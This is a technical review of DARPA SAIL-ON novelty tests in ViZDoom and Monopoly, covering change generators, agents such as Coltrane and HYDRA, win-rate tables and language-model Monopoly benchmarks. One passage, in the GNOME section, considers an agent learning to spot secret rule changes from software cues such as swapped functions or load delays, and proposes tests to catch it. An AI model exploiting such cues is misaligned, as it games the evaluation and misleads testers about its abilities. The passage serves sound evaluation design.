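In 2019, DARPA gave Diane Cook and Larry Holder just over $1 million to build a framework for testing how well AI systems adapt to unknown environments, according to Washington State University's *IQ test for artificial intelligence systems* (2019). For SAIL-ON, their team built a novelty generator that runs ViZDoom, Cart-Pole and a smart home where the agent must work out what a resident is doing.

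*WSU Portable Generator*, Washington State University's documentation for the public release, describes how a game proceeds. At each step the agent receives a feature vector, which lists facts about the current situation, and optionally pictures. It replies with an action. Bercasio and colleagues, who used this version for their experiments, describe the list as general information about enemies, items and the player. The agent can step in four directions, turn 45 degrees left or right, shoot, or do nothing.

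The list removes most of the perceptual difficulty, since an agent doesn't have to find a monster in a dark corner or distinguish a health pack from a trap. Navigation can also be reduced to geometry. *VizDoom Pathfinding AI*, a student project by Balcarcel supervised by Holder, describes a program that receives the coordinates of the walls, works out where the rooms and doorways are, and searches for a route. It needs no training and handles unfamiliar maps. The step-by-step exchange also removes much of the need for quick reactions, so the game becomes mainly a test of tactics.

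A list can make some changes easy to detect. Washington State Magazine gives two of Holder's examples: enemies that teleport to other rooms, and a game with no spare ammunition. An agent can detect a teleport by comparing an enemy's position in two successive lists, while a player watching the screen might think a second enemy had appeared. The missing ammunition may be easy to notice, but an agent that used to fire freely because it could always pick up more still needs a new strategy that wastes fewer shots.

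The generator supports informed and uninformed trials. In informed trials it can add hints at several levels, so researchers can measure how much an agent gains from being told more about the change. The public release contains only sample changes, in easy, medium and hard versions. By default it switches to the changed game after 30% of a trial, so in a 100-game trial the change always starts at game 31. Researchers need to vary that setting to measure detection fairly.

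### Exploring when mistakes can kill

ViZDoom has eight actions, far fewer than Minecraft, where an agent chooses what to craft, which block to break, which item to place and whom to trade with. A change in Minecraft may require an action the agent has never needed before. A trained ViZDoom agent has probably used all its actions many times, so a change is more likely to alter what they do or when they are worth using. The agent still has many strategies to choose from, since eight actions allow more than a billion different sequences of ten steps.

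Experimenting is riskier in a shooter than in Minecraft, where trying the wrong recipe wastes only time and perhaps some materials. In a shooter, trying a new way past a monster can end the game. In one standard scenario described in the Farama Foundation's *Default scenarios/environments*, part of ViZDoom's documentation, an agent that runs straight for its goal dies because it ignores the monsters along the way. Dying early also leaves the agent with few observations to learn from.

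A careful agent could experiment while no enemy is near. It could turn once, compare its new direction with the one it expected, and check whether it had lost health. It could also lose a game on purpose to learn something, because death ends only that game and the agent keeps what it has learned until the trial is over. In a trial with 70 changed games, losing three that it would otherwise have won lowers its AUS, the pass rate over all the changed games, by only about 0.04. That loss is worthwhile if the experiments teach the agent how to win more of the remaining games, but an agent that treats every death as equally bad would never accept it.

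### How Bercasio and colleagues made their changes

Bercasio and colleagues report the most detailed results for this version of ViZDoom. In their method, a program generates changes, and a developer selects and builds them. The table shows the average time each of the method's six steps took.

| Step | ViZDoom | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the abstract model | Varies | Varies |
| 2. Generate at least 100 changes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
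| 3. Read through them and pick one | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 4. Add it to the real game | 45 minutes for the first, then 20 | 60 minutes for the first, then 20 |
| 5. Test it on a baseline agent | 30–60 minutes | 1–2 hours |
| 6. Revise or discard it | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

The last five steps take between an hour and a half and almost four hours in total, in line with the two to four hours the paper reports per change. Much of that time is spent running the games in step 5, which the developer only has to start. The developers found the first step difficult, and mistakes made there carry over into the changes. For example, their Monopoly model included an extra turn that their simulator didn't have, so the program produced variations on a rule that didn't exist.

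In the third step, the developer may also combine parts of several generated changes. Bercasio and colleagues expect developers to get better at this as they learn which kinds of change tend to affect an agent. This experience saves time, but it could also bring back some of the bias the program was meant to reduce if developers keep choosing the kinds of change that worked before.

### Six changes to ViZDoom

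Each game had four enemies, four health packs, four ammunition packs and four traps. The baseline was a reinforcement-learning agent that had practised on 100 normal games. It won 991 of 1,000 normal games and then played 1,000 games with each change.

| Change | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| The player loses 1 health point every 7 steps | 52.6% |
| The player loses an ammunition clip every 40 steps | 46.0% |
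| The game rotates the player by 90 degrees every 3 steps | 39.8% |
| Changing position costs 1 health point | 31.5% |
| Turning costs 2 health points | 0.4% |
| After any turn, the game rotates the player another 15 degrees to the left | 0.0% |

With 1,000 games per change, chance would rarely move these figures by more than about three percentage points. But the figures all come from one agent, and another agent might have struggled with different changes.

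The two worst results both involve turning, which the agent needs for aiming. If each turn takes away two health points, a player that starts with Doom's usual 100 and finds no health packs will die after 50 turns, even if no enemy hits it. Lining up shots by stepping sideways might work better. When changing position reduces health, it makes more sense to stay put, turn towards the enemies and let them come. An agent would have to work out which action was hurting it, because a general rule such as "do less" could leave it standing in the line of fire.

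The change with the 0.0% result may be the easiest to work around. A left turn now rotates the player by 60 degrees instead of 45, and a right turn by 30. The agent presumably kept choosing turns that would have been correct in the normal game and ended up facing the wrong way. A player who knew the new angles could face 12 directions by turning right repeatedly, compared with eight before, and could step sideways to correct the remaining error. The game is probably still winnable, and an agent that tracks its own direction could detect the change from a single turn in a quiet moment.

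All six changes affect the player's body or supplies. None alters how anything looks, so they don't test perception, and none alters how the enemies behave. The changes handicap only the player, which helps explain why the drops in performance are so large.

### The same method in Monopoly

In the Monopoly half of the study, a reinforcement-learning agent played against three identical rule-based opponents. It won an average of 69.4% of normal games over 20 runs of 10,000 games each. Bercasio and colleagues then had it play three 10,000-game tournaments with each change. They called the effect high if the win rate rose or fell by more than 9%, and medium if it moved by 4% to 9%.

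These percentages appear to be relative to the agent's normal win rate, although Bercasio and colleagues label them "absolute". One of the reported drops is 99.9%, but the agent normally wins only 69.4% of its games, so its win rate can't fall by 99.9 percentage points. The lowest threshold, 0.66%, also fits this reading. The agent averaged 6,943 wins per run with a standard deviation of 45.66, which is 0.66% of that average.

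The paper also describes nine changes but reports results for twelve. The next table pairs the nine descriptions with the first nine results, on the assumption that both are in the same order. The results are averages over the three tournaments, and the last column applies the relative change to the normal win rate of 69.4%.

| Change | Relative change in wins | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Players gain $1,000 when they pass Go | −21% | 55% |
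| Players lose $500 when they pass Go | +5% | 73% |
| Players move only when both dice match | −28% | 50% |
| Players gain $25 at the end of each turn | −27% | 51% |
| Players receive property from a trade only if they are in jail | −19% | 56% |
| Players receive cash from a trade only if they are in jail | −16% | 59% |
| A property returns to the bank once someone pays rent on it | −29% | 49% |
| Nobody pays rent unless the owner is in jail | −99.9% | 0.1% |
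| The last bidder in an auction can't collect money | −96% | 3% |

The three results without a description are a 15% rise, a 49% drop and a 21% drop. Eleven of the twelve changes therefore had a high effect and one had a medium effect. The three tournaments for each change gave very similar results.

The agent's win rate in Monopoly can drop even if it understood the new rule. Most of these rules apply to all four players, and four equally good players would each win 25% of games. Extra cash may keep weaker players from going bankrupt, which would make the agent's skill matter less. The reverse could explain why it won slightly more often when passing Go cost money. This can't explain the two near-total collapses, which took the agent far below 25%. Perhaps those rules put its particular way of playing at a disadvantage, or few games ended with a clear winner. The win rates alone aren't enough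 to tell which explanation is right.

In relative terms, the mildest ViZDoom change cut the agent's wins by 47%, while seven of the twelve Monopoly changes cut the Monopoly agent's wins by 16% to 29%. This doesn't show that agents in shooters are more brittle, because the two experiments used different agents and different changes, and the Monopoly agent's opponents usually had to follow the new rule too.

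### Whether an agent can recover

Bercasio and colleagues measured how much the changes disrupted a trained agent, but not how well an agent could adapt to them. The ViZDoom agent learned only in a separate training phase, so the 0.0% result shows what happens when an agent plays 1,000 games without updating its strategy. An agent that learned during those games might have recovered after ten of them, or never. The researchers also didn't check whether any strategy could do better. They could have tested this by training a new agent in the changed game from the start. If that agent won often, it would show that adaptation was possible, and its win rate would give adaptive agents a target.

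Coltrane (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, *Coltrane*, 2025) does try to adapt, and is designed to recognise important changes immediately and characterise them from few observations. Holder and colleagues explain that it keeps a model of how its world works and looks for the smallest revision that would account for a surprise. It then plans with the revised model by simulating many possible sequences of actions, and learns to judge better which are promising. With the altered turns, for example, it might replace 45 degrees with 60 for left turns and 30 for right turns, without changing what it knows about enemies and ammunition. This could take a handful of observations, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent might have to relearn how to aim.

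Loyall and colleagues demonstrated Coltrane on several changes to ViZDoom and Monopoly. Holder and colleagues' review of that work gives no scores, so it doesn't show how much performance Coltrane recovered or how many games that took.

### Other Doom tests with changing conditions

Other researchers have used Doom to test agents that play from pictures. *LevDoom* has four scenarios, including collecting health packs and dodging projectiles, each with five levels of difficulty. *DoomSuite*, a collection that includes these environments, lists changes to wall textures, object sizes and the height of the agent's viewpoint. According to its documentation, most of these changes wouldn't make the game harder for people. Many would make no difference to an agent that reads Washington State's feature list, because a repainted wall has the same coordinates. LevDoom therefore tests the visual part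 of the problem, which the SAIL-ON version largely removes, but it tests generalisation to new conditions rather than recovery from an unannounced change.

Varied training can help with such differences. In *MazeExplorer*, Harries, Lee and colleagues had agents collect keys in Doom mazes and found that randomly varying the game during training could improve the agents' results on unseen maps. Lombardi and Holder (2023) had agents first learn basic skills and then learn when to use each one. On various ViZDoom tasks, these agents did better than agents that had learned their skills in a random way. This design might make recovery easier, because an agent could stop using a skill that no longer worked and keep the others, but testing this would require changing the game partway through.

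COOM comes closer to such a test because the conditions change while the agent is still learning. According to the Farama Foundation's *Third-party environments*, it arranges eight Doom scenarios into sequences of 4, 8 or 16 tasks. Some sequences keep the goal and vary the textures, enemies and obstacles, while others also change the goal. But the boundaries between tasks are clearly defined, so an agent doesn't have to discover that the old task has ended. Researchers could hide those boundaries to test whether an agent notices the change.

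## Monopoly: changes to the rules of a game against opponents

Cause and effect are harder to connect in Monopoly than in ViZDoom, where an agent that loses health whenever it turns can trace the loss to the turn. A run of bad rolls can defeat a Monopoly player who invests well, and a player can win despite overlooking a new rule. Three opponents also compete for the same properties, and most new rules apply to them too.

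### The rules that matter

Each player starts with $1,500, moves by rolling two dice and collects $200 for passing Go. The 40 squares include 22 streets in eight colour groups, four railroads and two utilities. A player who lands on an unowned property may buy it, and opponents who later land there pay rent. The rent on an empty street is low but climbs steeply with houses, which the owner can build only after owning the whole colour group. Railroads can't have houses, but their rent rises from $25 if the owner has one railroad to $200 if the owner has all four. Players who run short of cash can sell houses or mortgage property, and those who still can't pay go bankrupt.

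Players often have to trade to complete a colour group, because its squares tend to end up with different owners. Houses cost money immediately but earn nothing until an opponent lands on them, and in the meantime the owner has less cash to pay rent elsewhere. The agent has to judge investments that pay off late, if at all. Luck comes from the dice and from two 16-card decks of payments, fines and moves. Bercasio and colleagues used a slightly simplified version of the game, in which doubles give no extra turn and players leave jail automatically after one turn.

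### Telling a changed rule from bad luck

Some changes take only one observation to detect. If the symbolic state lists a new price for a street, luck can't explain it. Detecting a loaded die takes more observations. Suppose the die lands on six a quarter of the time instead of a sixth. After 80 rolls, the expected surplus of sixes is twice the standard error for a fair die, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. Four players make 80 rolls in 20 turns each, so one game can provide enough evidence.

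A rule change takes much longer to detect from the agent's own results. If a new rule cuts its win rate from 75% to 65%, the drop can be distinguished from luck, by the same standard, only after about 75 games under the new rule, which is most of a 100-game trial. In *Decision Making in Monopoly using a Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2021), one learning agent played five runs of 2,000 games and won between 1,522 and 1,551 in each, so luck had little effect over that many games. For the same agent, the standard error would be about four percentage points over 100 games and about 13 over the last ten games of a trial.

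An agent can do better by watching the dice directly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, by a team from Arizona State University and Tufts University, describes an agent that keeps a running estimate of how likely each face is. In its simplest form, the estimate for a six on a six-sided die is

(sixes rolled + c) / (total rolls + 6c),

where c is a number of imaginary rolls of each face, which represent the agent's initial belief that the die is fair. If c is 10 and 20 of the first 60 rolls are sixes, the estimate is 30/120, or 25%, although the die has landed on six 33% of the time. A larger c protects the agent from overreacting to a lucky run but makes it slower to recognise a loaded die. The agent uses the estimate to calculate where each player is likely to land, so it can start adjusting before it is sure enough to report a change.

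Changes in an opponent's behaviour are harder to detect. An opponent that stops offering trades may have a new strategy, or it may have nothing worth trading. The agent also can't see everything its opponents do between its own turns.

### GNOME and its tournaments

The SAIL-ON evaluations used GNOME, short for "Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments". According to the project's web page at USC Information Sciences Institute, the simulator is public and the institute developed it with researchers from Purdue University. GNOME keeps the simulator separate from the agent. The simulator sends the game state through a fixed interface, and the agent sends back its decisions. This lets testers and agent builders work independently, as DARPA wanted.

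A trial in GNOME is called a tournament. If the change comes at game 10 of a 40-game tournament, the agent plays nine normal games and 31 changed ones. The timing of the change varies slightly between tournaments. The main score is the win ratio, the share of games the agent wins. Testers calculate it for the normal games, for all the changed games and for the games near the end.

Kejriwal and Thomas describe a secret library of 45 to 50 changes to classes, attributes and representations, with several tournaments for each change. The three opponents are baseline agents of two types. The simpler type builds houses and offers to sell property when it is low on cash. The more advanced type also proposes swaps that would complete a colour group, and can make offers to several players at once.

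Even if testers keep a change secret, an agent with access to the running program could detect it through the software instead of the game, for example by looking for the function that the testers swapped in. Kejriwal and Thomas trust teams not to do this. They expect each team's agent to use only its prior model of the game and what any player could observe, including opponents' actions.

An agent that learns could pick up a software cue that its builders never intended it to use, so their good faith may not be enough. For example, if changed games took slightly longer to load, the delay would reveal the change. Testers could check for this by running tournaments in which they alter the code but not the game. An agent that often reported changes in those tournaments would probably be relying on software cues.

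Conversely, an agent that could have coped with the new rule may crash on an unfamiliar colour name. The testers therefore ran each agent before the formal evaluation to make sure it worked. They also released small sets of changes they had already used from time to time, so that teams could learn from their failures before facing the rest.

### Recoloured squares and a third die

Turning Boardwalk alone lime-green matters so much because its owner can then build houses without owning Park Place. In the standard US game, Boardwalk costs $400, Park Place $350 and each house on Boardwalk $200. A player normally has to own both squares, which together cost $750, before building the first house. After the change, a player who lands on Boardwalk early can buy it and three houses for $1,000. The rent is then $1,400, almost as much as a player's starting cash.

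Park Place is now the only dark-blue square, so its owner can build immediately too. Li, in *Markov Chains in the Game of Monopoly*, puts the chance of landing on Boardwalk at about 2.5% per turn. With three opponents, Boardwalk's owner can expect one of them to land there about once every 13 rounds. An agent that owns Boardwalk but misses the change may spend those rounds trying to buy Park Place instead of building.

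A third die changes the chances of moving between particular squares in one roll:

| Move | Two dice | Three dice |
|---|---|---|
| Park Place to Boardwalk (2 squares) | 1/36 | 0 |
| Oriental Avenue to Connecticut Avenue (3 squares) | 2/36 = 1/18 | 1/216 |
| One railroad to the next (10 squares) | 3/36 = 1/12 | 27/216 = 1/8 |

Three dice can't add up to two, and only three ones add up to three. Opponents are therefore less likely to land on two streets of the same colour in a row, which Kejriwal and Thomas say reduces the expected income from a colour group. Railroads remain a good source of income, and a player who lands on one is now more likely to land on the next.

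The longer moves probably have the larger effect. Leaving aside jail and cards, a player with two dice moves seven squares per roll on average and lands on about one square in seven. With three dice, the average is 10.5 squares. The player still collects $200 at Go on each trip around the board, but lands on about a third fewer properties and so pays less rent.

The same arithmetic applies to another of GNOME's changes, which extends each of the two tax squares to five squares in a row. Players normally land on a tax square about 2/7 times per trip around the board, but after the change they do so about 10/7 times. At the $200 per visit that Kejriwal and Thomas give, the average tax rises from about $57 to $286 per trip, more than the $200 players collect from Go. An agent should then keep more cash in reserve. If a street were extended instead, the agent should try to buy it, even at a high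 price.

### A change that can keep a game from ending

In another demonstration, every street turned green except Boardwalk and Park Place. This left two colour groups, and completing the green one required all 20 of its streets. A player who acquired both Boardwalk and Park Place could build on them and bankrupt the others, but the two squares usually went to different players. Each tried to buy the other's square, but neither would sell, because their fixed rules made them overvalue the chance of completing the group. Each player collected $200 on every trip around the board, so nobody went bankrupt and the game could go on forever.

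Kejriwal and Thomas suggest that an adaptive agent could buy up the railroads. But if an opponent lands on each railroad once in every seven trips around the board, four railroads with a rent of $200 each would cost that opponent only about $114 per trip, before cards and other payments. Railroads alone would be unlikely to bankrupt anyone. Breaking the deadlock might require a better trade offer, such as one that gives the other player enough cash and property to make selling worthwhile.

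Ordinary Monopoly games can also go on forever, so an endless game doesn't prove that a rule has changed. In *Estimating the probability that the game of Monopoly never ends*, Friedman, Henderson and colleagues (2009) put the probability at about 12% for two players with very simple strategies. Endless games also complicate scoring. If testers count an unfinished game as a win for nobody, an agent's win ratio can fall even when the agent has understood the change.

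### The knowledge-graph agent

*Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* presents an agent that stores its knowledge in two graphs. The knowledge graph contains facts about the board, such as the colour of Boardwalk. The rule graph contains if-then rules. For example, if a player on Baltic Avenue rolls a five, the player moves to Vermont Avenue. The agent reports a change when a rule or a supposedly fixed fact no longer holds. For dice and cards, it reports a change only when its confidence that the probabilities have shifted is high enough.

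When the rule graph makes a poor prediction, a program searches for a small edit to the graph that would improve the prediction. It can add a condition to a rule, remove one or write a new rule. The agent is designed to play imaginary games with the corrected rules between its real turns and learn from them. A neural network makes the decisions using the state of the game and the relevant part of the knowledge graph.

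The agent missed about a quarter of the secret changes in USC's tests but never raised a false alarm. The developers tested adaptation themselves by having the agent play against a rule-based opponent. In one test, they raised the price of some properties to $1,499, leaving a player who bought one with the starting cash with $1. In another, they cut some rents to zero. The agent's win rate fell from about 48% to 25% and returned to about 50% with retraining. An ordinary learning agent without the graph also recovered fully, but took longer.

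The graph therefore made relearning faster, but the experiment doesn't show that the agent could adapt during a tournament. The developers ran the retraining offline, which SAIL-ON's rules don't allow, and started it themselves instead of waiting for the agent to detect the change. They also left out the imaginary games and tested the rule graph only on predicting the next state of the game, after it had learned from up to 200 turns. Its errors fell quickly but never disappeared, and even small errors could add up over a whole imaginary game.

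### Agents that correct their rules and plan again

The agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* needs no retraining. It compares possible moves by estimating the value of the position each would lead to. The estimate adds up the value of its property, the rent it expects to gain or lose in the short and long term, and the potential of its best colour group. It calculates this last part as

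potential rent / 2^(number of squares still missing).

A player who owns only Boardwalk is normally one square short of the full colour group, so the agent divides by two. If Boardwalk becomes a group of its own, no square is missing and the agent divides by one. The formula can thus respond to the new colour without a special rule. The agent also rejects any move that would leave it with too little cash to survive a bad roll.

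Independent testers ran this agent against three baseline agents. The table compares it with the best competing team in each category. In this evaluation, "representations" included the properties' positions and colour groups.

| Change | Detected | Detected: best competitor | Games won | Games won: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Classes, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
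| Classes, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Classes, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attributes, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attributes, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attributes, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Representations, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
| Representations, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Representations, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

Detecting more changes often didn't mean winning more games. With the hard new classes, the agent detected twice as many changes as its best competitor but won far fewer games. With the hard changes to representations, it missed about two thirds of the changes but still won more games than normal.

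A later agent from the same universities, described in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, also tries to work out exactly what has changed. After each turn, it compares the state it predicted with the actual one. Suppose a player with $500 pays the fine to leave jail, which is normally $50. The agent predicts that the player will have $450 left, but observes $477. It then tries every possible fine from $1 to $500, finds that only $23 matches the observation, and updates the fine. It also reports a change if an action fails when all its conditions are met, or succeeds when one isn't.

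To choose a move, the agent simulates a few actions ahead with the corrected rules, then estimates the rest. It does this several times for each option and compares the averages. The simulations are short partly because the dice and opponents create many possibilities, and partly because any error in the corrected rules would grow with each simulated action.

The outside testers used more than 60 changes and at least 600 tournaments of 100 games each. They focused on changes to the actions available to players, interactions such as loans between them, and relations such as a requirement to build on every square of a group in the same turn. The agent raised no false alarms and detected every change except 20% of the hard changes to relations, which show up only when a player takes a particular action. The next table gives its win rates before and after the change, calculated from their ratios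 to a baseline of 65%.

| Change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 92% → 99% | 84% → 88% | 89% → 93% |
| Interactions | 81% → 85% | 93% → 87% | 79% → 74% |
| Relations | 96% → 95% | 86% → 79% | 98% → 94% |

The changes had little effect on the agent's win rate, which never moved by more than seven points. However, the win rates before the changes ranged from 79% to 98%, even though all of them were measured in normal Monopoly. Either the normal phases were too short to measure the win rate well, or something besides the rules differed between tournaments. In both cases, a shift of a few points is weak evidence of how well the agent adapted.

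The developers' own comparison is more informative, because it used the same planner with and without the part that handles changes. That part raised the win rate in changed games from 76% to 83% for actions, from 68% to 82% for relations and from 73% to 90% for interactions. Correcting the rules seems to have helped, although the results varied by five to nine points around each average. But even without that part, the agent won more than two thirds of its changed games, so much of its success came from being better at Monopoly than its opponents.

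### What a win means when opponents don't adapt

A win shows only that the agent did better than the other three players. If a new rule confuses everyone, an agent can play worse and still keep its win ratio, as long as its opponents' play declines more. This may be why the earlier planning agent won 94% of games after the medium changes to attributes, compared with 76% of normal games. Its best competitor's win rate also rose, from 64% to 69%.

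The strength of the opponents matters as much as their ability to adapt. The same agent won 76% of normal games against three baseline agents, but when two copies played in the same game, each won only about 40%. The later agent's developers tested two copies of it against a fixed-rule player and a hybrid agent that combines learning with fixed rules. The copies together won 86% of the games, and the hybrid won 12%. Yet a hybrid agent of this kind had won 77% of its games against three fixed-rule players. Kejriwal and Thomas also found that their more advanced baseline agent could do worse when a second copy joined the game, which helped weaker players.

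Fixed-rule players can be poor opponents in other board games too. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) tested simple programs against pairs of language models in ten modern strategy games. A program that followed fixed rules scored 10.0% on average, compared with 44.6% for one that searched many moves ahead and 0.8% for one that played at random.

An agent that plays fixed opponents can learn their strategies as well as the new rule. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), people and language models generally won more often against bots with fixed strategies than against more complex bots that adapted. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 learned to exploit the fixed bots faster than people did. A rising win ratio in a Monopoly tournament could therefore mean that the agent has found its opponents' weaknesses. A tournament against the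 same opponents without the rule change would show how much of the improvement comes from exploiting them.

Adaptive opponents would make the test harder but wouldn't make the score easier to interpret. If all four players adapted equally well, each would win about a quarter of the games, the same as if none had adapted. *Agent Island*, a contest between language models, uses adaptive opponents because it is designed to rank the players. To measure adaptation, testers also need opponents that behave the same way in every agent's trial.

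### Language models in Monopoly

Researchers have started testing language models in Monopoly, but with the standard rules. In *FinBoardBench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each played four games against three other language models. The nine won 13.9% of their games, well below an equal share of 25%. They often bought property when they were short of cash. Forty-seven purchases left them with less than $500, and 23 of those left them with less than $200. A language model judged that 45 of the 86 completed trades they had proposed were harmful to them.

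The win rates are less informative than the mistakes because the models played so few games. Their combined win rate of 13.9% is five wins in 36 games, and nine players exactly as good as their opponents would do that badly about 8% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's win rate of 75% is three wins in four games, and at least one of nine such players would do that well about 37% of the time. The models also played with their extended reasoning switched off. When three of them used it, they won two games out of 12 instead of none, but 12 games are too few to show whether it helped.

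Tests with altered rules exist for other board games. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reworded the rules of simple games such as tic-tac-toe without changing the games themselves. Language models often recognised the original game, and their play hardly changed. This is like recolouring Monopoly's two dark-blue squares lime-green, which leaves the old strategy working. *The Othello AI Arena* (2025) changes the game itself by altering the board and the capture rules, and it limits the time to adapt. It also describes one experienced board-game player who discovered that pieces could now capture across blocked squares. While unsure of the rules, the player relied on cautious strategies that work in many games. In Monopoly, a comparable strategy might be to hold on to cash until the new rule is clear.

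Chance also makes the problem harder for language models. In the grid game of *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), a hidden "weather" setting can change partway through and make actions less reliable. A failed action could be bad luck or the first sign of a change, and the model has to keep testing to find out which.

A GNOME-style evaluation of language models would need far more games than Hu and colleagues ran. The 2023 evaluation of the planning agent used at least 60,000 games. Testers could use fewer if they scored decisions as well as wins. For instance, they could give a model Boardwalk and $1,000 just after Boardwalk changes colour, and check whether it builds there or keeps bidding for Park Place.

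## How the four games differ and how one agent fares in several

An agent may cope with changes in one game because of something particular to that game. DARPA therefore wanted to test SAIL-ON's agents in several domains, and the four games make very different demands. The table describes the versions that the SAIL-ON teams used.

| | Angry Birds | Minecraft | ViZDoom | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
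| What the agent observes | Outline, colour and position of every object, or a picture | Map, inventory and recipes, or a picture | List of facts about enemies, items and the player, with optional pictures | The board, including owners, prices and cash |
| Actions | Aim a shot and time a tap | Move, break, place, craft, trade | Step, turn, shoot or wait | Buy, build, trade, bid, mortgage |
| Time pressure | Little: the bird waits | Little: the game waits for each command | Little: the game waits for each action | None |
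| Hidden information | Mass, friction, bounciness | Contents of other rooms and chests | Enemies' next moves | Order of the cards, opponents' strategies |
| Other players | None | Traders and a rival | Enemies | Three opponents |
| When effects appear | After the shot has played out | Immediately | Usually immediately | Often many turns later |
| Cost of a failed experiment | A bird, and perhaps the level | Time and materials | Health, and perhaps the game | Cash, and perhaps the game much later |

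Angry Birds is a good test of whether an agent can infer hidden physics from a few shots, but not of whether it can correct a mistake partway through a shot. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) points out that the launch sets the bird's path early, but the consequences emerge only after the bird hits something.

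Minecraft is well suited to testing whether an agent can find the broken step in a long plan and replace it. ViZDoom is a better test of caution, but it has no crafting, so an agent never has to build a new solution from tools and materials.

Monopoly is the best of the four for testing whether an agent can tell a change from bad luck, and whether it can adapt while opponents pursue their own plans. It involves no physics and almost no perception. None of the four, in these versions, tests whether an agent can adapt quickly enough when the game keeps running while it decides what to do.

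### Putting the games on one scale

Measuring how complex each game is might let researchers predict how hard it is to adapt in that game and compare an agent's results across games. Doctor and colleagues proposed a measure that separates intrinsic complexity, which belongs to the game and the task regardless of who is playing, from extrinsic complexity, which depends on the agent's skills. For example, a rock in the road is a serious obstacle for a robot vacuum cleaner but a trivial one for a bulldozer.

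They estimate both kinds with three quantities. Dimensionality is the size of the problem, such as the number of possible states or the length of the sequence of decisions that leads to success. Sparsity concerns how rare successful strategies are. Diversity concerns how varied the game's elements are, and how hard it is to tell good choices from bad ones. For the number of possible games, they use

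log₁₀(bᵈ) = d × log₁₀ b,

where b is the number of branches at each step and d is the number of steps in a game. The pogo-stick task has 43 possible actions and takes successful agents about 500 steps, which gives 500 × log₁₀ 43, or about 817. The number of possible games therefore has more than 800 digits.

Doctor and colleagues cover Cart-Pole, Monopoly and the pogo-stick task, but not Angry Birds or ViZDoom. Their three-dimensional Cart-Pole lets the cart move in two directions and adds flying balls. The table's value of 130 for Monopoly is calculated from their figures for branches and game length.

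| Measure | Cart-Pole | Cart-Pole in 3D | Monopoly | Pogo stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible states (power of ten) | 6 | 24 | up to 80 | 60 |
| Branches per step | 2 | 4 | 12 | 43 |
| Average steps per game | 50 | 50 | 120 | 500 |
| Possible games (power of ten) | 30 | 60 | 130 | 817 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 11.7% | 5.4% | 0–25%, probably near 0 | Near 0 |
| Diversity (entropy) | 20.6 | 100.0 | 0.5–1.0 | 0.87 |

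The numbers for the different games aren't fully comparable. Minecraft's 43 branches are actions the agent can take, while Monopoly's 12 are outcomes it doesn't choose, namely the possible totals of two dice plus staying in jail. The figures for possible games are based on the maximum length of 100 steps in Cart-Pole but on the average length in Minecraft. The researchers calculated diversity from sensor readings in Cart-Pole, from each player's chance of winning in Monopoly, and from the information needed to describe the scene in Minecraft. They also say that diversity peaks when entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, is near 0.5, yet they treat Monopoly's value of almost 1 as a sign of great complexity.

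Even a sound figure may be a poor measure of difficulty. To estimate sparsity in Minecraft, Doctor and colleagues simplified the task to walking 12 steps to a tree and chopping it down. Of the possible 13-action sequences, 792 succeed, or fewer than one in 10¹⁸. An agent acting at random would almost never get the wood, but a planner that knows where the tree is solves the problem immediately.

One of their comparisons tests the measures against an agent's performance. Raising gravity in ordinary Cart-Pole from 9.8 to 250 metres per second squared roughly halves the average performance of DQN, the standard learning agent. The number of states and actions stays the same, the share of successful action sequences falls only from 11.7% to 11.2%, and diversity falls from 20.6 to 17.6 even though the task is harder. The measures reflect the larger size of three-dimensional Cart-Pole but barely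 reflect the effect of this change in gravity, so they are unlikely to predict how hard a particular change is to adapt to.

A measure based on agents does respond to gravity. The researchers trained DQN agents with different numbers of layers at one level of gravity, tested them at another, and recorded the smallest network that could balance the pole. Stronger gravity required more layers, while weaker gravity made less difference. But this measure requires running agents in the changed game, which a prediction was supposed to make unnecessary. The result also depends on the type of agent. The Cart-Pole agent described earlier, which simulates each push before choosing one, lost little performance when gravity changed. Doctor and colleagues leave open how complexity relates to difficulty.

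### HYDRA: repairing a model

Testing one design in several games shows more directly whether it can adapt in general. Mohan and colleagues built HYDRA agents for Angry Birds, the pogo-stick task and a three-dimensional version of Cart-Pole. HYDRA plans using a model of each game that describes the agent's actions, events such as a collision, and continuous processes such as a bird's flight. Gravity is a single number in that model, so HYDRA can correct it without changing the rest of the model.

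It adapts in four steps:

1. HYDRA makes a plan, carries it out and records what happens.
2. It simulates the same plan in its model and compares the predicted states with the observed ones.
3. If they differ too much, it searches for a small change to the model that would have predicted what happened.
4. It uses the repaired model to plan from then on.

For the comparison in step 2, the general formula is

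C = (1/n) × Σ γⁱ × ‖observed state i − predicted state i‖,

where n is the length of the record and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Small errors build up during a simulation, so γ gives later differences less weight. HYDRA starts a repair when C exceeds a threshold.

In step 3, each elementary repair raises or lowers one number by a fixed amount. HYDRA applies a candidate repair, simulates the old plan again and recalculates C. It favours candidates that lower C with few changes, and stops when C falls below the threshold.

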